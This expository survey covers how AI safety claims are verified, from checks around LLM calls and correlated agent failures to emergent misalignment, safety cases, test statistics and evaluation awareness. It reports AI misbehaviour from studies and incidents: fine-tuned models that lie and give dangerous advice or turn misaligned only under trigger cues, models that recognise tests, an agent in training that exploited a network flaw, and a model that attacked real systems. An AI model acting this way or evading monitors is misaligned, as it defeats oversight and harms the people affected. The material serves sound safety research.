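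The programs contained 5,017 constraints, nearly twice the 2,699 that their calls needed, but they left 63% of the needed ones at least partly unmet. Although 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, only 5.3% met all their needed constraints. Many of the checks tested whether a reply had the right format, but the missing ones would have tested whether the program should act on it. Of the constraints on the request itself, 67% were only instructions to the model, which nothing in the program verified.

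STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No" and treats any other reply as approval. The prompt and the check each look reasonable alone, but together they approve a topic when the model answers "no" in lower case or refuses to answer.

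An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, shows how one part of a program can disable safeguards in other parts. Two later parts are written to block an action if the check reports an error, but the check converts its own errors into ordinary approvals, so neither safeguard ever takes effect.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* also reports that manual screening ruled out 1,407 of the 1,697 unmet constraints as security risks, some because a later check stopped the bad value and others because the only consequence was a crash or a worse answer. The 63% figure therefore shows how incomplete the checks are but is a poor measure of how dangerous the agents are. Another analyst might also have listed somewhat different constraints.

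The needed constraints also differ from a quotient in that they come from the purpose of each call, whereas a quotient comes from the contracts of the system and all the other parts. A program that met every needed constraint could still fail as a whole. To compute a quotient, its developers would first have to write formal contracts for the other parts, which is difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language.

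### When the model is one of the running parts

In the robot study, the language model finished its work before the robot started to move. The controller it chose was ordinary code, so Damera and colleagues could test it in 482 scenarios and then install it unchanged. They did not test a language model controlling the robot. Such a model might stay within the turning limits in every test and then exceed them after an unusual input. A program between the model and the drive could enforce those limits, but it would have more difficulty ensuring that the robot keeps a safe distance and still reaches the dock.

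A contract for such a part usually has to allow for some failures, but the quotient can still be useful if the contracts are about rates. Incer, Badithela and colleagues computed a quotient for a self-driving car's object detector, a learned component, from the contracts for the car and for its control system. At a distance of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, the detector had to recognize at least 70.5% of pedestrians for the car to meet its safety target.

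Combining several parts that each fail occasionally is harder. If four parts each satisfy their contracts on 75% of missions, there may be no mission on which all four do. Engineers often avoid this problem by assuming that the parts fail independently and multiplying their success rates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed.

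Whether the overlap helps or hurts depends on how the system combines its parts. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of missions and their failures overlap this much. Both then fail on about 9.5% of missions, compared with 1% if the failures were independent. If the second agent is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, it adds almost no protection. If the system needs both agents to succeed, the overlap helps, because both succeed on about 89.5% of missions instead of 81%.

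Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but that choosing one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

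## Fine-tuning on one set of requirements and behavior under another

The theorem about ideal stand-ins relied on an unsafe design that may be impossible to build. A counterexample that nobody would ever build is also enough to refute a strict implication. But developers get their models from training, which is more likely to produce some kinds of model than others. P may therefore be a reliable guide to Q among the models that training could realistically produce, even though P does not imply Q.

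This dependence on the training process can also cause harm. Training examples specify a model's behavior only on the training prompts. The process determines how the model behaves on all other prompts, sometimes in ways nobody wanted.

### Implication relative to a training process

Let C be a class of systems. P implies Q relative to C if every system in C that satisfies P also satisfies Q:

for every M in C, if M ⊆ P, then M ⊆ Q.

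This is ordinary implication if C contains every possible system, and only joint compliance if C contains a single model that satisfies both documents. For trained models, a useful choice between these extremes is the set of all models that one process would produce. A process means a starting model, a set of training data, and a training method with its settings. It can produce many different models because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these chance choices.

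Hardly any model follows a long specification on every prompt. If no model in C satisfies P, then P vacuously implies Q relative to C. In practice, P and Q therefore have to be defined by thresholds, such as complying on at least 99% of test prompts.

With accurate payment records, the shop's policy P′ caps refunds at 100 euros only for customers who have logged in, while Q caps all refunds at 200 euros, so P′ does not imply Q. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and all the examples are sessions with logged-in customers. The model might learn never to refund more than 100 euros to anyone, because that is simpler than a rule that exempts customers who have not logged in. If every run of this fine-tuning process produces a model with that simpler rule, P′ implies Q relative to the process.

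Suppose the shop adds some sessions in which the agent pays anonymous visitors 500 euros. These sessions comply with P′, and every model trained on them may too, but the models can now learn to treat strangers differently and violate Q. The implication from P′ to Q then fails, even though neither policy has changed.

Nobody can inspect every model a process would produce, so the evidence has to come from repeated runs. A process that fails about a quarter of the time can still produce ten runs without a failure.

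### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior well outside that task. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

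The training examples broke a rule about secure code and had nothing to do with politics or medicine. A model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would have fit them just as well, but fine-tuning produced a model whose behavior also changed outside coding.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four model families. They compared each original model with one version trained on insecure code and another trained on secure answers to the same kind of request. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

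| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not lower the scores of the two OpenAI models, so their decline came from the flaws in the insecure code rather than from training on code. The Qwen models lost 11 and 5 points after training on secure code, which suggests that fine-tuning itself caused part of their decline. None of the four models lost a statistically detectable amount of general knowledge after training on insecure code.

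Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because the reader no longer has to assume that the assistant is malicious. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose. So changing only the users' messages prevented the broad misalignment that had previously accompanied the insecure code.

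### Why the process links unrelated rules

The leading explanation concerns the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate from the text it first trains on. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

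On this account, fine-tuning strengthens the malicious character because such a character is more likely to write insecure code, and the model then shows the character's other traits too. Two logically unrelated rules can thus be linked in a model because the same kinds of people break both in the training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In their experiments on four open-weight models, strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

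Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. When GPT-4o answered a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people, it chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. The share was 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the change.

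Behavior after fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded prompts on the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behavior at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score for that behavior is

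(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Versions trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

The insecure-code data did not reproduce the original effect in this study. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard eight questions was 0.00, although the score for discrimination was 0.18. Emergent misalignment therefore depends on the particular training process, and a developer can't assume that it will or won't occur with a new model. There is also reason for caution about the extreme scores. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, which could account for some of its bad answers, and the fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's network unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination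 only once.

Their results also show that a model's score on one test can reveal little about its score on another. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors.

### Preventions that leave the problem in place

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment can try to train it away. Wang and colleagues found that 35 further training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, removed nearly all of it from GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such quick repairs. It describes an experiment in which a few good examples also seemed to realign a model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. With lengths equalized, the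 models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common methods of preventing the misalignment remove it or only hide it. They asked the standard questions in their usual form, then again with cues from the training data. For example, they asked for the answer as a Python string, or changed a question about a boring road trip to one about a boring fishing trip.

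| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% good recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of ordinary chat | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code with an educational purpose | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

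Let P be the requirement to answer the standard questions acceptably almost every time, and Q the same requirement when the answer must be a Python string. The original GPT-4o satisfies both. The version trained on 20% insecure code still satisfies P but clearly violates Q. An auditor who had learned from ordinary models that those satisfying P usually satisfy Q would have approved this version.

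The preventions still helped. Ten thousand chat examples reduced misalignment to a very low rate even with the cues. When the prompt mentioned a class, the educational version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, unlike the educational version of GPT-4.1. But a developer could not have identified the most dangerous of the four models in the table from their results on the standard questions.

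Tan and colleagues proposed another way to prevent broad misalignment, called inoculation prompting. During training, they put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code, and they removed it for testing. Because the bad behavior fits the instruction, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. This almost eliminated broad misalignment, though the models still wrote insecure code. The method also worked for a data set of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also caused misalignment.

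The model may instead learn to misbehave when it sees a similar instruction. Tan and colleagues could still provoke misaligned answers with the prompt "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues did so with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Their results also varied widely with the random seed. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. Without a system prompt, the inoculation suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of those nine models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Although every run used the same data and method, testing one of these models would not have reliably predicted how another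 would behave.

### Training on written principles

Developers also hope for beneficial generalization, in which a model that learns a set of principles applies them in situations its training never covered. Recent experiments show that this can happen but can also easily fail.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) trained models from scratch and added short comments to about 10% of the documents in the initial training data. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has read, applying principles from a written constitution. All the models then received the same final training in answering users. The researchers tested them on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them so that patients can still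 get the drug.

Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of text, chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often when the text included the comments from the beginning than when it never included them. Adding the comments only near the end of the initial training brought no such improvement. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the reduction was only about 2 points.

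The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on the final training, appearing only when the example answers were in the voice of the same reflective assistant, not when they were the ordinary answers from the source data. The principles therefore carried over with only one combination of early and late training. The researchers measured which of two options each model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. This gives some evidence about the models' priorities, but weaker evidence about what they would do as agents.

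*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines whether following some rules leads a model to follow others. The models had to choose a ship for each trading voyage under a fictional charter with seven clauses. Before fine-tuning, some models were trained on documents about the whole charter, while control models were trained on unrelated text. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the clauses.

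Let P be the five demonstrated clauses and Q the other two. A dispatcher can obey P and ignore Q, so P does not imply Q. After fine-tuning, both versions of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the five clauses fully. The control followed the other two 19% of the time, compared with 53% for the version given documents about the charter. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. Compliance with P predicted compliance with Q better in the models given the documents, but it was still far from guaranteeing it. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses.

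A second experiment changed the fine-tuning data slightly. In all 8,192 original examples, the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable, so the examples could not teach the model which aim to pursue. On new voyages where the two aims conflicted, the version of GLM-4.5-Air that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, compliance fell to 13%. Some decline was to be expected because the new examples broke the charter, but changing 2% of the data was enough to reverse the model's usual choice.

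The altered model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Changing the training method had a similar effect. Giving a version of Gemma 4 text about the charter before fine-tuning it on example answers raised compliance by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, the increase was only 8 points when the model answered without reasoning first. When it did reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word to narrow down the options, but still chose the most profitable ship.

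### A stricter goal that is easier to learn

A developer can sometimes keep strict implication and use it to improve training. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The user writes the goal as a combination of simple tasks, each requiring the agent to reach one region while staying inside another. For example, a robot might have to reach a middle room and then the exit without touching a wall. Existing methods turn such a goal into rewards, but a vague goal can give the agent too little guidance.

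If the agent does badly on one of the tasks, AutoSpec examines its attempts and makes the goal more precise in one of four ways:

- It can shrink the target region to the part that successful attempts reached, or remove places where attempts failed from the safe region.
- It can add a waypoint in the middle of a long route.
- It can drop starting points from which the agent tends to fail.
- It can send the agent through another region from which the target is easier to reach.

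The first change shows why meeting the new goal implies meeting the old one. If b is the original target and H is the area around the points that the agent reached, then the new target is b ∩ H, which lies inside b, so an agent that reaches the new target has also reached b. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that, for all four changes, every run that meets the new goal also meets the original one.

The stricter goal is therefore never easier for a given agent to meet, but it helps because its rewards guide training toward a different and better agent. In a test with nine rooms, the original target included a trap the agent could not escape. Removing the trap from the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%.

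The proof does not show that the agent will succeed, and in the 100-room tests the agent still failed about 40% of the time. AutoSpec also needs some successful attempts to learn from. When the agent was trained with LSTS, a method that spread its effort across all the tasks at once, it never completed some of them, so AutoSpec had no successes on those tasks to use. Ambadkar and colleagues note that no program can avoid such failures entirely, because whether an agent meets even a simple goal is undecidable in general.

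In one test, dropping starting points raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, but the 80% may count only runs that began at the remaining points. If so, it doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds from all the original points, and the narrower starting region is an extra assumption, like the login condition in the refund policy.

### Why a new version needs new tests

When a developer updates a model, the data, the training method or the starting model changes, so the new version comes from a different process. If P strictly implies Q, the developer only has to test the new version against P. If P implied Q only relative to the old process, the developer has to test it against Q as well, even if neither document has changed.

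Minder and colleagues tested the effect of an apparently unrelated update by training their finished models further on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry material. The success rate of directly harmful requests in one benchmark rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The models that had learned the constitution's principles from the beginning had no clear advantage on this benchmark, although they remained ahead on the moral dilemmas. The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

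Mixing in 3,000 examples from the earlier safety training brought the success rate back to about 2%. These were small research models, not successive versions of a product, but the developer of a larger model could make the same kind of update for equally innocent reasons.

Repeating the old tests would have caught this regression, but it might miss the kind that Dubiński and colleagues found, which appeared only when a prompt resembled the new training data. So after an update like this one, a developer should also test the model on harmful requests that look like chemistry lessons.

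## Safety-case claims and the test results beneath them

Safety cases often use test results to support claims much broader than the tests themselves. Suppose a model responds safely to 300 harmful requests, and its developer concludes that it is safe to release. The results don't imply that conclusion, because the model could still respond unsafely to the next request. The developer needs further premises, many of which are matters of judgment.

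### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack." Evidence is a test result or another established fact, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Most claims are too broad to test directly, so the writer of the safety case divides them into subclaims, and divides those again until evidence can support each one.

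A step from subclaims to a claim is deductive if the claim must be true whenever all the subclaims are. If we treat each claim as the set of behaviors that make it true, this means

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ ⊆ C,

so the subclaims together imply the claim. An inductive step only makes its conclusion more likely.

For example, a shop might claim that its agent never refunds more than 200 euros. It could support this with two subclaims that together imply it: every refund goes through a checkpoint, and the checkpoint blocks any refund above 200 euros. The evidence for the second subclaim might be that the checkpoint blocked 300 attempted overpayments. Concluding from this that it will block all future ones is an inductive inference.

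A defeater is a reason a step may fail. It can contradict the claim, as a record of a 500-euro refund would. It can discredit the evidence, for example if the tests used an old version of the checkpoint. It can also break the link between the evidence and the claim, for example if all 300 attempts were in euros and the shop also pays refunds in dollars. In the last two cases, the claim may still be true, but the shop hasn't shown that it is.

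Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew this kind of criticism. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Anthropic's less capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, which does not imply that the risk was high.

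### An argument from inability

Lee and colleagues cite a safety-case template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Unlike some safety cases, it doesn't rely on people or other models to watch the system. The developer lists the ways the model could help attackers, chooses test tasks that stand in for each kind of attack, decides how to run the tests and then reports the results.

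| Step | Type | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from each listed kind of attack is acceptable, so the total cyber risk is acceptable | deductive only if the list is complete and the risks are acceptable in combination | a kind of attack that nobody listed |
| The model cannot do the test tasks, so it cannot help much with the attack | deductive only if useful help requires those tasks, which is a judgment | an attacker who can do those tasks and needs help only with the rest |
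| The model failed the tests, so it cannot do the tasks | inductive | better tools, more attempts or further training |

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and no test can settle that.

A single success refutes the claim that a model can't do something, but no number of failures proves it, because a better prompt might have worked. An argument from inability also stops holding as models improve. Developers can hardly use it for the most capable models now that several of these models have broken into real companies' systems. They have to argue instead that a model won't misuse its abilities or that safeguards will stop it.

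Another option is to argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. But Lee and colleagues note that the older system, whether human or automated, was often never formally certified. The comparison then supports a claim of acceptable safety only if one also assumes that the older system was acceptably safe.

### What OpenAI requires at each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

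Under the guidelines, as described in IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers should review each safety argument, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should also be accountable for the argument. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, extends the approach from training to release. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. A safety case for the move therefore has to show that the model and its safeguards, taken together, are good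 enough for the new setting.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | training and testing in isolated environments | isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | employees' everyday work | alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | the public and other organizations | alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Here alignment means that the model itself behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so its safety case for research depends on the model being isolated. When employees start using the model for their work, it is no longer isolated, because it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Even a perfect safety case for research would therefore not imply that internal use is safe.

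The exact wording of a subclaim matters too. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This does not imply that it can stop a misbehaving model within 35 seconds, because somebody first has to notice the problem and give the order. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

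### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts it will receive in use, and testers draw N prompts from the same population, at random and independently. The probability that they see no failures is

(1 − p)^N.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. After a clean result, the testers can reject every value of p that would have made it less likely than some small number β. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^N = β, so

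p = 1 − β^(1/N).

If a model passes N independent, randomly sampled tests without a failure, developers can state with confidence 1 − β that its failure rate is no higher than 1 − β^(1/N). At 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and the bound is roughly 3/N.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

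The 30 clean runs of the warehouse robot, for example, belong in the first row. A claim that a model fails at most once in 10,000 prompts needs about 30,000 clean tests. Even this claim may be too weak for a popular product, because one that handles 10 million conversations a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were 1%, only 4.9% of batches of 300 tests would produce no failures. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

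Testers can easily invalidate the bound without noticing. If a developer changes the model after every failure and runs new tests until a batch is clean, the final batch overstates the model's safety. If 20 versions each fail on 1% of prompts, the chance that at least one passes 300 tests by luck is 63%. An accurate count includes the earlier failures, and with one failure, the testers would need about 473 tests, rather than 299, to support a failure rate below 1%.

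The tests also have to be independent. If testers produce 300 prompts by rewording ten originals, they may learn little more than from ten tests, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. The judge has to recognize failures too, because if it misses half of them, the bound doubles.

### When real use differs from the tests

The bound applies to prompts like those in the tests. Let t(x) be how often input x occurs in testing, d(x) how often it occurs in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. If no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing, then

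Σ d(x)f(x) ≤ w Σ t(x)f(x).

The failure rate in deployment can therefore be up to w times the rate in testing. If some inputs are 50 times as common in deployment as in testing, a 1% bound on the failure rate becomes a 50% bound.

This worst case is possible. Suppose customers who have not logged in make up 1% of a shop's test sessions but half of its real ones. If the agent fails with all of them and nobody else, it fails in 1% of test sessions and 50% of real ones.

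If an input never occurs in testing, no finite w covers it, and the tests provide no bound. Attackers make this problem worse because they look for inputs that cause failures. A model may fail on only one prompt in a million, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time.

Testers can reduce the difference by using records of real work. Before employees get access to a new model, OpenAI replays logs from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the model tends to behave. But the logs come from earlier use, and people may give a more capable model different tasks.

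Testers can also set a separate bound for each kind of input. If the model fails on at most 1% of inputs of each kind, it fails on at most 1% of any mixture of them, so the bound still holds when some kinds become more common. However, the safety case then has many more subclaims, each of which could be wrong.

### How doubts add up

Suppose a claim follows deductively from 20 subclaims, and each has a 1% chance of being false. The claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of that is at most

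20 × 1% = 20%.

Suppose a safety case depends on 20 subclaims, each with a 1% chance of being false. The probability that at least one is false is 18.2% if the subclaims are independent, and 1% if they are all true or all false together. An author who doesn't know how they are related has to allow for a probability as high as 20%, or reduce the doubt about each subclaim to 0.05% to keep the total at or below 1%.

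The chances of error in separate confidence bounds add up in the same way. If testers set 20 bounds at 95% confidence each, they may have no guaranteed confidence that all 20 hold, because the 5% chances of error can add up to 100%. To be 95% confident in all of them, they can set each at 99.75%. They then need 597 tests without a failure on each kind of input for a bound of 1%, or 11,940 tests in total.

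Adding safeguards has the opposite effect if each can prevent the harm alone. OpenAI combines alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring so that one can compensate when another fails. But the safeguards protect less if they tend to fail together, as with agents that check each other's work. For example, a model capable enough to escape its sandbox may also be better at evading the monitor. A safety case that multiplies the safeguards' failure rates therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent.

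### When models recognize tests

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would given the same prompt in real use. A model that can recognize tests may behave differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to tell which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better with transcripts of agents than with ordinary chats.

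Developers still treat this as an open problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses models' awareness of tests together with the question of whether results from the company's fixed tests carry over to real use. OpenAI supplements those tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in them. It fails at rate q on the tests it doesn't recognize and in all real use. Its failure rate in testing is then

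(1 − r)q,

while its failure rate in deployment is q. If the model recognizes 90% of tests, a bound of 1% in testing allows a failure rate of 10% in deployment, and 300 tests are about as informative as 30. If it recognizes every test, testing more provides no further information about real use.

This is another case of deployment differing from testing. If the model recognizes 90% of tests as tests, it takes only 10% of them to be real, so situations it takes to be real are ten times as common in deployment. But the testers cannot detect this difference by comparing prompts, because the prompts could be identical in every respect they thought to check.

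A model doesn't always behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it took them for a simulation. Testers therefore can't tell whether their results are too optimistic just from knowing that a model can recognize tests. They have to measure how its behavior changes when they add or remove signs of a test.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

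A safety claim backed by good evidence can still fail because it doesn't match the rule it is supposed to address. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version's threshold is met when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

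In logical form, the threshold applies when

(observed or expected) and attributable.

| Doubling observed | Doubling expected | Plausibly due to AI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes | met |
| no | yes | yes | met |
| no | no | yes | not met |
| yes or no | yes or no | no | not met |

So "we have not observed a doubling" does not imply "we have not met the threshold". Anthropic would also have to show that it does not expect a doubling, or that AI could not plausibly be the cause.

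Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low without accepting every step of the argument, since it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

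METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the result as progress roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

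Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable but does not strictly follow, because METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks and the policy concerns overall capabilities. The two baselines may also differ. METR's estimate is too low for this purpose if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, since its baseline was then faster than the policy's. The estimate could be too high if progress before AI's contribution had included a faster sustained period.

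*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended filing for a stock market listing, dated November 10, in which the company determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anyone who relied only on the system card for a safety case would have missed that the company's threshold applied.

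### Whether to put a number on confidence

Most safety arguments express their overall confidence in words, such as "very low risk". Some researchers want to calculate it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign each claim, assumption and piece of evidence three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favorable and s unfavorable observations, their usual formulas are

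belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

After 300 clean tests, belief is 0.993 and uncertainty is 0.007. With a neutral starting point of 50%, the expected probability is 99.7%. This is best understood as the chance that the model passes the next similar test, because 300 clean tests don't justify 99.7% confidence that it never fails.

The method also requires a number for each inference. Its author has to state how likely the conclusion would be if the premise were true and if it were false, and justify both figures. Suppose an expert thinks that a model that passes such tests has an 80% chance of being safe in deployment, and that one that doesn't has a 50% chance. The expected probability that the model is safe is then

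0.997 × 0.80 + 0.003 × 0.50 ≈ 79.9%.

With 30,000 clean tests instead of 300, the result rises only to 80.0%. Almost all the remaining doubt therefore comes from the step between testing and deployment, which would be easy to miss in a verbal argument. A developer should spend its money on that step rather than on more of the same tests.

Critics object that nobody measured the 80%. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined methods of this kind in 2017 and constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible results. They found little evidence that the methods would produce trustworthy figures in practice. The figures can rarely be checked afterwards either, because catastrophic failures are rare and each AI system is used only briefly.

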